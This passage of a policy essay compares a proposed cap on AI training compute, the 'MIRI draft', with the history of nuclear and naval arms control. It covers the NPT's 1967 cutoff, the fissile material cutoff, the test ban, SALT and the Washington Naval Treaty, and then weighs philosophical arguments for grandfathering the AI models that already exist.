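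The second alternative is hard to contain because any state that feels threatened could use it. Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 May, 17 days after India began. Singh's stronger argument is that India had waited 24 years after its first test before testing again, and no country had rewarded its restraint.

### States on the wrong side of the date

Pakistan and Israel also stayed outside the treaty. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

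South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It was the first country to dismantle a nuclear arsenal, but it received no special status for having had one because it had missed the 1967 cutoff. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation*, South Africa then took a leading part in the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, the outcome Singh complained of.

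North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

The countries that export nuclear technology punished India for its first nuclear test. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, and from 1992 they generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India could not do that without exposing its weapons programme. In September 2008, 34 years after the test, the group exempted India from this rule. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian plants and continue its halt on testing.

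The waiver gave India much of what it wanted in trade, but India is still not a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX(3). China has opposed India's membership of the suppliers' group on the ground that India has not signed the treaty. domain-b's *Joining nuclear ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet* reports that India's representative told a UN committee there was "no question" of joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state. A resolution before the committee urged India, Israel and Pakistan to join on those terms.

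The table gives each state's position and the size of its arsenal. The warhead figures are rounded estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for January 2025 and include retired warheads.

| State | First test | Position under the treaty | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,500 |
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,200 |
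| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | 600 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 180 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
| Israel | None confirmed | Never joined | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Withdrawal disputed | 50 |

Britain has about 45 more warheads than India, and Russia has more than twenty times as many as Britain. Yet the treaty classes both Russia and Britain as nuclear-weapon states and excludes India from that class.

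### The case for the line

Defenders of the treaty point to the countries that never built a bomb. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that American intelligence in the mid-1960s thought as many as 15 countries had incentives to become nuclear powers. Only five more countries have built weapons since: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its weapons, so nine states have them today.

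A group of UN experts estimated in 1967 that a modest force of 100 plutonium warheads with bombers and missiles would cost about $1.7 billion over ten years. They thought six countries could afford a better force and about 20 more could afford the modest one. Shaker identifies 18 of these countries from the experts' figures, among them Canada, West Germany, Japan, Sweden, Egypt and Brazil. Fourteen of the 18 have never built a bomb, and all 14 are now members of the treaty.

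The National Security Archive acknowledges that it is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused. West Germany, Japan and Canada had American protection, and Shaker regards security as the main reason states want nuclear weapons. But the treaty gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were also abstaining. Egypt and Brazil gained something from that, though the five recognised nuclear states gained more.

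The fixed date helped in a narrower way, by preventing countries that tested later from joining as recognised nuclear powers. Otherwise, a bomb would have brought them official status as well as protection. The choice of 1967 is harder to defend, because the two governments that wrote the rule had tested in the 1940s and gave up nothing by setting that date.

China's position on the treaty changed with its interests. After the United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in August 1967, a Chinese commentary accused them of reducing other countries to protectorates so that they could remain "nuclear overlords". China stayed out of the treaty for almost 24 years, then joined in 1992 as one of its five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

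### Fewer warheads, the same five states

The treaty did not limit how many warheads the five recognized nuclear states could build. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Most of the increase was Soviet. The American stockpile had already reached its maximum of 31,255 in 1967.

By January 2025 the world had about 12,000 nuclear warheads, some 83 percent below the peak. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states all kept their status as the numbers fell, and India got no closer to gaining it. The treaty still allows the five to build more, and China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2019 without breaking any treaty rule on numbers.

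Members review the treaty every five years, and the five recognised nuclear states promised disarmament at the 1995, 2000 and 2010 conferences. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession, which would have answered Singh's 1998 complaint, at least on paper. The last draft dropped this principle, along with criticism of the five for modernising and expanding their arsenals.

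The five nuclear-weapon states opposed those passages together. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five removed one specific disarmament commitment after another from the draft, even though the United States and China were arguing about each other's arsenals at the same conference. Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility.

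The conference broke down over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the document to a vote. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the conference might have broken down over something else if it had not done so over Iran.

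No member left, and the treaty still has 191 parties. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that support for it remains strong in words but weak in action. The next review is due in 2031. After 56 years, the states without nuclear weapons have kept most of their commitments but still cannot get a disarmament timetable from the nuclear-weapon states.

### How far the parallel with a training cap holds

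A training cap would restrict the leading AI developers more than the treaty restricted the five nuclear-weapon states. The Soviet Union could add some 30,000 warheads after 1968 without breaking the treaty, but under a cap an American company could not lawfully train its next large model. In 1967 Trivedi demanded a freeze on stocks and an end to manufacture by everyone, which is quite close to what the MIRI draft would do to models. India's first objection to the treaty therefore does not apply in the same form to a cap.

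The privilege would also take a different legal form, because a cap is a number of FLOP and its text need not name any state or sort members into classes. But if the cap were set below the compute used to train existing models, as in the MIRI draft, the owners of those models would in practice be a privileged class, since they would have something that nobody else could lawfully build.

The MIRI draft goes further than a bare cap by naming two states, the United States and China, and giving each a veto over changes to the limits. Trivedi complained of a "double veto" over amendments in the 1967 draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an Indian negotiator could raise the same objection to the MIRI draft.

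China might come to value the cutoff in the MIRI draft, as it came to value the treaty's, because DeepSeek-R1 is large enough to be one of the existing models the draft's cap would spare. For now, Chinese officials complain, as trailing states do, that caps would preserve the leaders' advantage. India, Brazil and Indonesia would be worse off than China because they have had much less chance to build models of that size.

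A model exempted from a training cap because it already existed would lose its value sooner than the status of the five nuclear-weapon states has under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty reserves that status for countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967, so no other country can ever qualify. A trailing AI developer could eventually match the leader's old model by improving its methods, unless governments kept lowering the cap. In that case, the gap between developers could last as long as the one between countries under the treaty.

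Staying outside a similar agreement on AI chips would be harder than staying outside the treaty was for India, which built its bomb without the suppliers' consent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield proposes using this concentration in a chip agreement modeled on the treaty, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. A country could qualify at any time by adopting suitable rules, so no cutoff date would exclude it. Its access would still depend on the countries that make the chips, and a state with a grievance would have little bargaining power.

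The treaty's past cutoff date would be difficult to copy in an AI agreement. An agreement that exempted every model in existence when it took effect would encourage companies to finish as many as possible first. Negotiators could prevent that by exempting only models older than some earlier date, but AI models become outdated much faster than bombs. With the treaty's 18-month interval, an agreement opened in December 2026 would have a cutoff in June 2025, before the release of GPT-5, so no leading model now in use would be exempt. In 1968, the five nuclear powers could accept a past date because they lost nothing by it, but the owners of today's best models would be giving up their main products.

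The treaty's history also bears on how long an AI cap should last. Governments that joined in its first years agreed to a 25-year term, which the 1995 conference extended indefinitely by majority decision. Finke recommends that an AI agreement begin with a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. A trailing state that agreed to exempt existing models on those terms would need to know whether it could refuse an extension when the period ended.

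## Whether limits on new activity have led to cuts in what existed

Some defenders of a training cap call it a first step and expect cuts in the leaders' existing models and chips to follow. Governments have tried to limit weapons in similar steps, and the table compares four attempts.

| | What the limit covered | What it spared | Who objected | Whether cuts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material cutoff (proposed 1993) | New plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | Material already made | Pakistan | No treaty; some cuts by other means, now stalled |
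| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Nuclear explosions | Test data, designers, laboratories and warheads | India | No cuts under the treaty |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads per missile, and bombers | American senators | Yes, under a treaty signed 19 years later |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships and battlecruisers | The ranking of the navies | Japan | Yes, at once, but the treaty ended in 1936 |

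### The fissile material cutoff

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. A ban on making more of them for weapons would restrict new activity, as a training cap does, and leave each country with whatever it had already made.

President Clinton proposed a ban on producing fissile material for weapons at the United Nations in September 1993. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the General Assembly called for a treaty that December in resolution 48/75L. Every member accepted the text, which did not mention existing stocks. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report by the British disarmament group ACRONYM, notes that earlier resolutions that included stocks had won huge majorities but never consensus.

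The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was given the task of drafting a treaty. It decides by consensus, so any member can prevent talks from starting. Canada's ambassador, Gerald Shannon, spent more than a year looking for a mandate that everyone could accept. Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt insisted that the treaty cover existing stocks. The five recognised nuclear powers opposed this, and so did India, which in 1967 had wanted those powers to freeze their stocks.

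*Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) set out a compromise. Its mandate repeated the UN's wording and covered only a ban on production, but Shannon's covering text added that any delegation could still raise past production, or the management of existing material, once talks began. Everyone agreed to the compromise because it postponed the dispute over these issues.

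ACRONYM records that the Conference set up a negotiating committee on this basis in August 1998, but the committee met for only a few weeks. In 2009 the Conference agreed on a plan to restart the talks, but Pakistan then blocked it.

In June 2014, Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, objected that a ban on production alone "would freeze the discriminatory status quo", according to *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. He complained that India had a larger stock and that the nuclear suppliers' 2008 waiver had opened foreign trade to India but not to Pakistan. With the waiver, India could run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for bombs.

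Pakistan's working paper *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015) argued that a production cutoff would be "cost-free" for its main supporters, because they had far more material than they needed and had already stopped making it. The record largely supports this. According to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, the United States stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1988, China in 1991, France in 1992 and Britain in 1995. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, made a similar point to reporters in 1996, saying she thought the nuclear powers had paused production because there was already too much material (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996).

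Pakistan's claim to have the smaller stock is weaker, because it depends on what counts as weapons material. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. IPFM's *Countries* profile of Pakistan estimates that it had 0.58 tonnes of plutonium and 5.3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2024. If the uranium is about 90 percent enriched, the two together are enough for roughly 260 bombs. India had about 0.7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for fewer than 90, and IPFM believes India's enriched uranium is mainly for submarines. On this count Pakistan has the larger stock. But India also had some 9.9 tonnes of plutonium from power reactors that inspectors do not monitor, which is less suitable for bombs but would be enough for more than 1,200.

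This explains why Pakistan wants the treaty to cover reactor-grade plutonium. Its 2015 proposal would leave alone the material in warheads and warhead parts but require "mutual and balanced reductions" in unused material set aside for weapons. So Pakistan was also asking to keep the part of its stock it valued most.

Pakistan has not changed its position since. In October 2025 Ahmad called a ban limited to producing fissile material "a non-starter" (*Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*). The refusal has been useful to Pakistan as well as principled, because Pakistan has kept making plutonium and enriched uranium. India has also kept making plutonium for weapons.

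Some stocks did shrink without a treaty. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. In the 1990s, both countries also promised never to use certain plutonium in weapons, but IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) describes that effort as stalled. The United States ended its programme for disposing of surplus plutonium in May 2025, and Russia formally left the joint disposal agreement that October. France now intends to make new warheads, as necessary, from material it took out of old ones.

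Of the four cases, the cutoff is the closest to a training cap, and a Chinese negotiator could make much the same complaint as Akram. A cap would lock in the gap between existing models, while American export controls would have a role like that of the suppliers' waiver. China could block a cap as Pakistan blocked the cutoff, since no cap would work without China. India and Brazil could not block one, because the MIRI draft needs only two governments to begin.

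The disadvantage might not last as long under a cap on AI training, because an old model may be obsolete within a few years, while plutonium made in 1970 still works in a bomb.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. By then the United States had carried out just over 1,000 tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, Britain and China 45 each, and India one.

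A nuclear test leaves behind measurements, computer programs that designers have corrected using those measurements, and people who can interpret both. The ban on testing did not remove any of these. The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection of old warheads, partly to keep its weapons designers in practice. The treaty also allows subcritical tests, in which scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

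India was one of the first countries to want a nuclear test ban. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, traces the idea to a "standstill agreement" that Prime Minister Nehru proposed in 1954, and finds that India was still enthusiastic when negotiations opened in 1994. India's position became much tougher after May 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended that treaty indefinitely without a timetable for disarmament.

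India then asked to drop the word "explosion" so that the treaty would also ban subcritical tests and computer simulation, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. In January 1996 its negotiators argued that an earlier treaty had driven testing underground and that this one should not drive it into laboratories. By August they were warning that simulation, using data from past explosions, would lead to "a fourth generation of nuclear weapons".

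In the Lok Sabha's debate *India's position with regard to Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996), Ramesh Chennithala, a member of parliament, objected that the treaty would close no weapons laboratory and that "no skilled scientist will sit idle". In a statement to parliament, foreign minister I.K. Gujral blamed the nuclear powers' wish "to retain their nuclear hegemony" (Gujral, 1996).

Mistry quotes John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency, as saying that looking after old weapons was "a far cry from the confident development of new ones". Holum listed projects that the nuclear test ban would cripple or end, among them an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Inspectors would have had little hope of detecting computer simulations, and India, which had asked for a verifiable treaty in 1993, dropped that demand in order to widen the ban. I think Holum had the stronger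 argument about new weapons, but India was right that the same ban would leave two states with very different abilities.

India also had security reasons, which it stressed less at first. As late as March 1996 it told the Conference that nuclear weapons were not essential to its security. In June, after an election had produced a weak coalition, it cited its neighbours' nuclear programmes and refused to sign. It then withdrew its monitoring stations from the treaty's network, hoping that the treaty could take effect without it. Two days later a new draft required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India called this a violation of its sovereignty and blocked the text in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September. India's delegate promised that India would never sign.

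The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India insincere and, according to RFE/RL (1996), thought it only wanted to keep its nuclear option. India's tests in May 1998 support his view. The Indian government then announced that it might accept some of the treaty's obligations, and by September the prime minister was promising not to delay the treaty's entry into force. India's objection to a ban on new tests weakened once it had fresh test data of its own, but it never signed the treaty.

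Other states also tested nuclear weapons before the ban. France broke its moratorium for a final series in 1995 and 1996, and China tested on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium starting the next day. A training cap could set off a similar rush to train models before it took effect.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. It has not led to cuts in test data, weapons designers or simulation programmes, though France did close its Pacific test site. The American and Russian arsenals were already shrinking for other reasons.

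India's wider ban would have resembled the MIRI draft's restrictions on AI research. Such restrictions address India's complaint, but they are hard to verify and would also hold back states that are behind.

### SALT I, START and New START

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. For five years neither country could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. They could add submarine launchers, up to a ceiling, only by retiring older launchers.

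| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed after retiring older ones | 710 | 950 |
| Long-range warheads, 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| Long-range warheads, 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 |

The 1972 warhead figures are American estimates from the time. The 1990 figures follow the counting rules of the later START treaty, which undercount bombs on aircraft.

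The Soviet Union had about 650 more launchers, and Senator Henry Jackson objected to accepting unequal numbers. Congress passed his amendment requesting that no future treaty leave the United States with lower numbers. But the United States was ahead in almost everything the agreement left out. It had about three times as many long-range bombers, and it had begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

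The freeze limited launchers, so both countries put more warheads on each one. The United States finished putting three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of its 496 Poseidon submarine missiles. Those 1,046 launchers could then carry about 6,600 warheads. Soviet engineers first tested similar missiles in 1973. Between 1972 and 1990 the American warhead total nearly doubled and the Soviet one quadrupled, while the number of launchers changed little.

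The Soviet Union gained more from the gap in SALT I than the United States did, but only because it could afford thousands of new warheads. An AI training cap would leave similar room for growth through post-training and inference. That growth would take chips and skilled staff, which the leaders have more of.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which set equal ceilings, in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never voted on the treaty. The first real cuts came under the INF Treaty of 1987, which required both sides to destroy a whole class of shorter-range missiles. START, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and both had met the limits by the end of 2001.

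SALT I helped in some ways, since the two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites and set up a commission to settle disputes. It is less clear that the freeze led to the cuts. By 1991 the arsenals were about equal, the Soviet economy was failing and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an end to the arms race. That September President George H.W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons that no treaty had ever limited, and Gorbachev did much the same within days.

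The last treaty in the series, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to 9,745. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones, and that work is slowing. China, whose arsenal has reached about 620, has refused to join talks with the United States and Russia while they have so many more warheads.

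A trailing state that signed an AI cap in the hope of later cuts like START's might therefore wait a long time. START's cuts came 19 years after the freeze, and the legal limits on the two arsenals lasted a little over three decades.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited existing ships from the start. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large fleets of battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships that each country should scrap.

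Under the final terms the United States gave up 26 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Britain 24 and Japan 16, counting both finished and unfinished ones. Nobody could begin a new capital ship for ten years, apart from a few agreed exceptions. After that, each navy could replace old ships only up to a fixed total:

| | Tons allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
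| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Hughes first offered to scrap about 846,000 tons of American ships, of which 618,000 were still under construction. The United States was mostly giving up a lead it expected to have in a few years, much as the owner of the largest AI model would if it cancelled the model's successor. But Hughes also offered to scrap 15 old battleships that were still afloat, whereas a cap on new training alone would not remove any existing models.

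Hughes wanted to base the ratio on existing strength, including unfinished ships. Japanese naval officers replied that without the unfinished ships, Japan would be entitled to 70 percent of the American total rather than 60. The difference mattered to them because they believed an attacking fleet needed to be one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70 percent and 1.67 times as large at 60 percent.

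American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that Japan would accept 60 percent of American tonnage in capital ships. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. Japan also avoided a shipbuilding race it could hardly afford, since its navy was taking roughly a third of the national budget.

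Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. When the government agreed in London in 1930 to extend similar limits to smaller warships, nationalists accused it of overruling the navy, and one of them shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who died the next year. By 1934 the officers who opposed the treaties controlled naval policy. Japan asked for the same upper limit for every navy, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

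Resentment of the ratio wasn't the only reason Japan left the naval treaties. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, and a government planning further conquest had little use for naval limits. But the ratio gave those who wanted to leave a popular argument, because it had made Japan's second-rank status a rule. Although all three navies had scrapped ships, Japan, which had the smallest, still felt shut out. A cut that took the same share of every state's AI chips could cause the same complaint.

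Japan might have done better to keep the naval treaty. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, is said to have remarked that the treaty's ratio restrained the other side. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70 percent expansion of the American navy, which Japan could not match. Even an unfair cap can leave a trailing state better off than the race that follows when the cap ends.

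None of the eight agreements that Finke surveys, including this treaty and START, sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly provide for members that want to leave early. Japan had to give two years' notice, whereas Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, long enough for members to stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up.

### When cuts followed

Cuts came when each side had something the other wanted gone. In 1922 Japan feared the unfinished American fleet, and the United States wanted to stop Japan's own building programme. By 1991 each superpower had about 10,000 long-range warheads aimed at the other. Pakistan and India had much less to offer the large nuclear powers, which accepted a test ban and a cutoff in the production of fissile material for weapons but would not negotiate over their own stocks.

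China is in a stronger bargaining position on AI than India was in 1996. Its developers are close behind the American ones, and the United States would gain from limiting how fast they add chips. But China could not offer to cut its best-known existing models, because they are open-weight and people everywhere have already downloaded them. Countries without a frontier developer would have to rely on a bargain between the two leaders, as France and Italy largely did in Washington.

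The timing of the cuts matters too. The Washington treaty listed the ships to be scrapped, so Japan did not have to trust that cuts would come later. On cuts, SALT I contained only a promise to keep negotiating, and the US and Soviet arsenals both grew for most of the next two decades.

Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because several were present at once. START had two nearly equal arsenals, a Soviet leader who wanted cuts, and inspection methods that the INF Treaty had just tested. The Washington conference had tired taxpayers as well as rival fleets. All four cases also concern weapons and the materials for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 would be a more hopeful fifth case. It started with modest limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and tightened them into a ban. It gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and later gave them money to help.

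Money may be the largest difference between these stocks and AI models. Battleships and warheads are expensive to keep, so scrapping them saved money, and Russia was paid for its surplus uranium. A leading AI model earns its owner billions of dollars a year, and no government in these cases had to give up anything that profitable.

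## Whether earlier holders have a fair claim to keep what they have

A government asked to give up models that earn billions of dollars a year may answer that its companies built them lawfully and have a right to them. Philosophers and economists have debated similar claims for decades, mostly about pollution.

The word grandfathering has an ugly history. Potts (2007), in *Trading Grandfathered Air*, cites the view that the first American grandfather clauses appeared between 1890 and 1910. Southern states then imposed tests on voters but excused men who could vote before 1867, and their descendants. Hardly any Black men qualified, although the clauses did not mention race.

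### Bovens's argument from first use

In 2009 the political philosopher Simon Caney wrote that no moral or political philosopher he knew of defended grandfathering. Bovens (2011) defended it in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, starting from John Locke's account of how common land becomes private property. People may fence off and farm part of a common if they leave enough equally good land for everyone else and take no more than they can use. Fencing has to stop once any more of it would make others worse off. Those who already have farms keep them, though some farms are large and some people have none.

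Bovens applies the same argument to the atmosphere. The first steam engine in England harmed nobody because the atmosphere could absorb its smoke. Countries then used more of that capacity until any increase would do damage. At that point, Bovens argues, the common should close, and earlier users have some claim to keep emitting in proportion to what they used while there was still room.

Unlike overfishing, one country's excessive greenhouse gas emissions do not stop others from doing the same, but they may flood Tuvalu. Bovens addresses this difference with an example in which farms spread until they threaten the countryside that people in a nearby city need for recreation. The authorities would block new farms, but few people would think the authorities had to redistribute the old ones. AI is similar, since one company's training run does not prevent another's, and a cap would be meant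 to protect everyone from the results.

Bovens calls the bare argument "problematic if not forthright laughable" and limits it with two further cases. In the first, a lake becomes crowded with boats around 1960, so the authorities license every existing boat and newcomers have to buy a licence from an owner. Bovens sees little wrong with this. In the second, governments freeze each country's emissions in 1960 in the same way, and poor countries cannot industrialise. A country without industry loses out in every part of life, whereas a person without a boat can find another hobby.

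In the other case, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, several people own wells and all but one run dry. Nozick thought the remaining owner might be allowed to charge high prices if careful management had saved the well, but not if it survived by luck. Bovens concludes that owners can lose their rights when keeping them does others serious harm, and that good management counts in their favour for a while, though an idle heir cannot claim credit for it.

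Bovens therefore defends emission rights that start unequal and converge over time, with rich countries helping to pay for the change.

### How well the argument fits models and chips

AI companies have a fairly good claim to have earned their models. They paid for their chips and engineers, and others with plenty of money have tried to match them and failed. But they also trained on text and images made by people all over the world, mostly without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

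The American claim to a larger share of the world's chips is weaker, at least against China. The United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips since October 2022, so it cannot call the difference between the two countries' holdings the result of a fair process. This objection has less force for Japan or Britain, whose companies were free to buy the same chips.

Companies that trained large models before any cap mostly left others free to do the same, and many made it easier by publishing their methods or weights. A cap would end that freedom, so whether it is fair to exempt existing models depends on what latecomers would lose. Today they can download a model a few months behind the best or pay to use a better one, so their position is a little like that of a boater who is shut out of one lake but can drive to another. Their position would be more like being shut out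 of industry if AI did most research and office work and the leading companies could withdraw access, as Anthropic had to do in June on Washington's orders.

Newcomers to Bovens's lake could also buy a licence, but a training cap creates none. A trailing state could therefore lawfully match the largest models only if an owner sold it one of them.

The argument also needs a reason why a second model would do harm that the first does not. Suppose developer A trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP two years ago, and training methods have become three times as efficient each year. Developer B could now match it with about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft's cap is 56 times lower than that, so B would have to stop well before its model matched A's.

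Defenders of the cap can reply that every additional holder of a powerful model adds to the risk of theft, misuse or accident, and that inspectors can count FLOP but cannot measure in advance how capable a model will be. These are good reasons to stop B, but they do not give A a right to stay ahead.

Bovens's argument protects investments that people made while there was room for everyone. It does not naturally extend to their replacements. A company might have a fair claim to keep chips it bought in 2025, but that would not entitle it to the same share of the chips made in 2030. A production limit that gave new chips only to owners of old ones would need a different defence.

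### Knight's argument from dependence

Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, rejects first use as a basis for rights because people born later find nothing left to claim, even if the chance to claim part of a common looks fair when everybody has it. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) also rejects Bovens's Lockean case, and instead defends grandfathering on grounds of luck.

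Knight distinguishes three versions of grandfathering. In the strong version, past use alone decides who gets what, and in the weak version it only breaks ties. Knight defends a moderate version, in which past use always counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it. Knight's reason is that people who have arranged their lives around high emissions lose more when they have to reach a given low level.

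In Knight (2013), *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, two equally rich parties, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. An equal split would take 5 tonnes from High and nothing from Low. Knight suggests giving High 6 and Low 4. The closest real pair was Australia and Germany, which had similar incomes in 2009 but emitted 18.2 and 9 tonnes per person. A limit of 6 tonnes for both would cut their emissions by 67 and 33 percent, while limits of 8 and 4 would cut both by about 56 percent.

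People have come to depend on AI models too. Companies have built software around them, and programmers have changed how they work. But it is the users who depend on them, and many live outside the leading states. A hospital in Brazil that relies on A's model has as good a claim to keep using it as one in California. Both need continued service, which does not require that A alone control the model.

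High would also give up more under Knight's proposal than A would under a training cap. High gives up 40 percent of its emissions and Low gives up 20 percent. Even strong grandfathering, which divides a smaller total in proportion to past use, would make everyone cut their use by the same percentage. A training cap lets A keep all its existing models and chips.

Caney objects to the strong version. Caney defines grandfathering as the view that fair shares depend on past shares and that holders should receive them free. Applied worldwide, this would deny poor countries the emissions required to meet basic needs. Caney thinks that grandfathering "seems perverse" and sees almost no case for it on grounds of justice.

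The complaint about basic needs is less serious for AI. A poor country needs electricity, and may come to need AI for its clinics and schools, but it can use a model without training one. The complaint that holders pay nothing applies fully, since the owner of a model exempt from the cap would get a legally protected advantage for free.

Knight agrees that basic needs come first and would give poor countries whatever emissions their development requires. Past use matters mainly in dividing the rest among rich countries. By the same reasoning, American dependence on large models might carry some weight in talks with China but very little in talks with India.

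The philosopher Axel Gosseries would deny compensation to people who should have seen that the arrangement they profited from was obviously illegitimate. For emissions, he thinks people should have known this from 1995. Knight replies that individuals are rarely responsible for what their countries do, and that the harm from driving a car is much harder to see than the harm from, say, owning slaves.

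That reply is stronger for the users of AI models than for the companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Training larger models afterwards broke no agreed limit, so calling this "obviously illegitimate" would be too harsh. But the companies could see that limits might come, and investors who paid for later models took that risk.

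Knight also objects to basing future shares on a single year, when a cold country might have had an unusually warm winter, and prefers an average over people's lives. Cutoff dates for models are arbitrary in the same way and could penalise a careful company. Anthropic delayed its next large training run, partly for security, so its new model might narrowly miss an exemption that a rival's model received.

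### Sparing existing models as the price of agreement

Even people who think grandfathering is unfair may accept it to get an agreement. Knight calls this the realist justification. If the largest emitters will not sign a climate treaty that ignores their interests, other countries may be better off giving them what they want than having no treaty.

Bovens compares this with making concessions to the Mafia, which may prevent a bloodbath but nobody considers fair. Knight argues that a shopkeeper may be right to pay protection money, but that this does not justify the extortion. John Rawls had earlier made the general point that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

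The philosopher G. A. Cohen showed why it matters who makes an argument. In his example, the argument is that children should be with their parents, a kidnapper will not return a child unless the parents pay, and so the parents should pay. A family friend could sensibly say this, but the kidnapper could not offer it as a justification, because his own choice makes the second premise true.

A cap on AI training would be nearly useless without the United States and China, so there is a strong realist case for exempting their existing models. Scher and colleagues can recommend the exemption in good faith because they are not the ones threatening to stay out. The American government could not justify it by saying that it would otherwise refuse to sign. India could accept the exemption for the sake of a safer world while denying that it was fair and continuing to ask for it to end.

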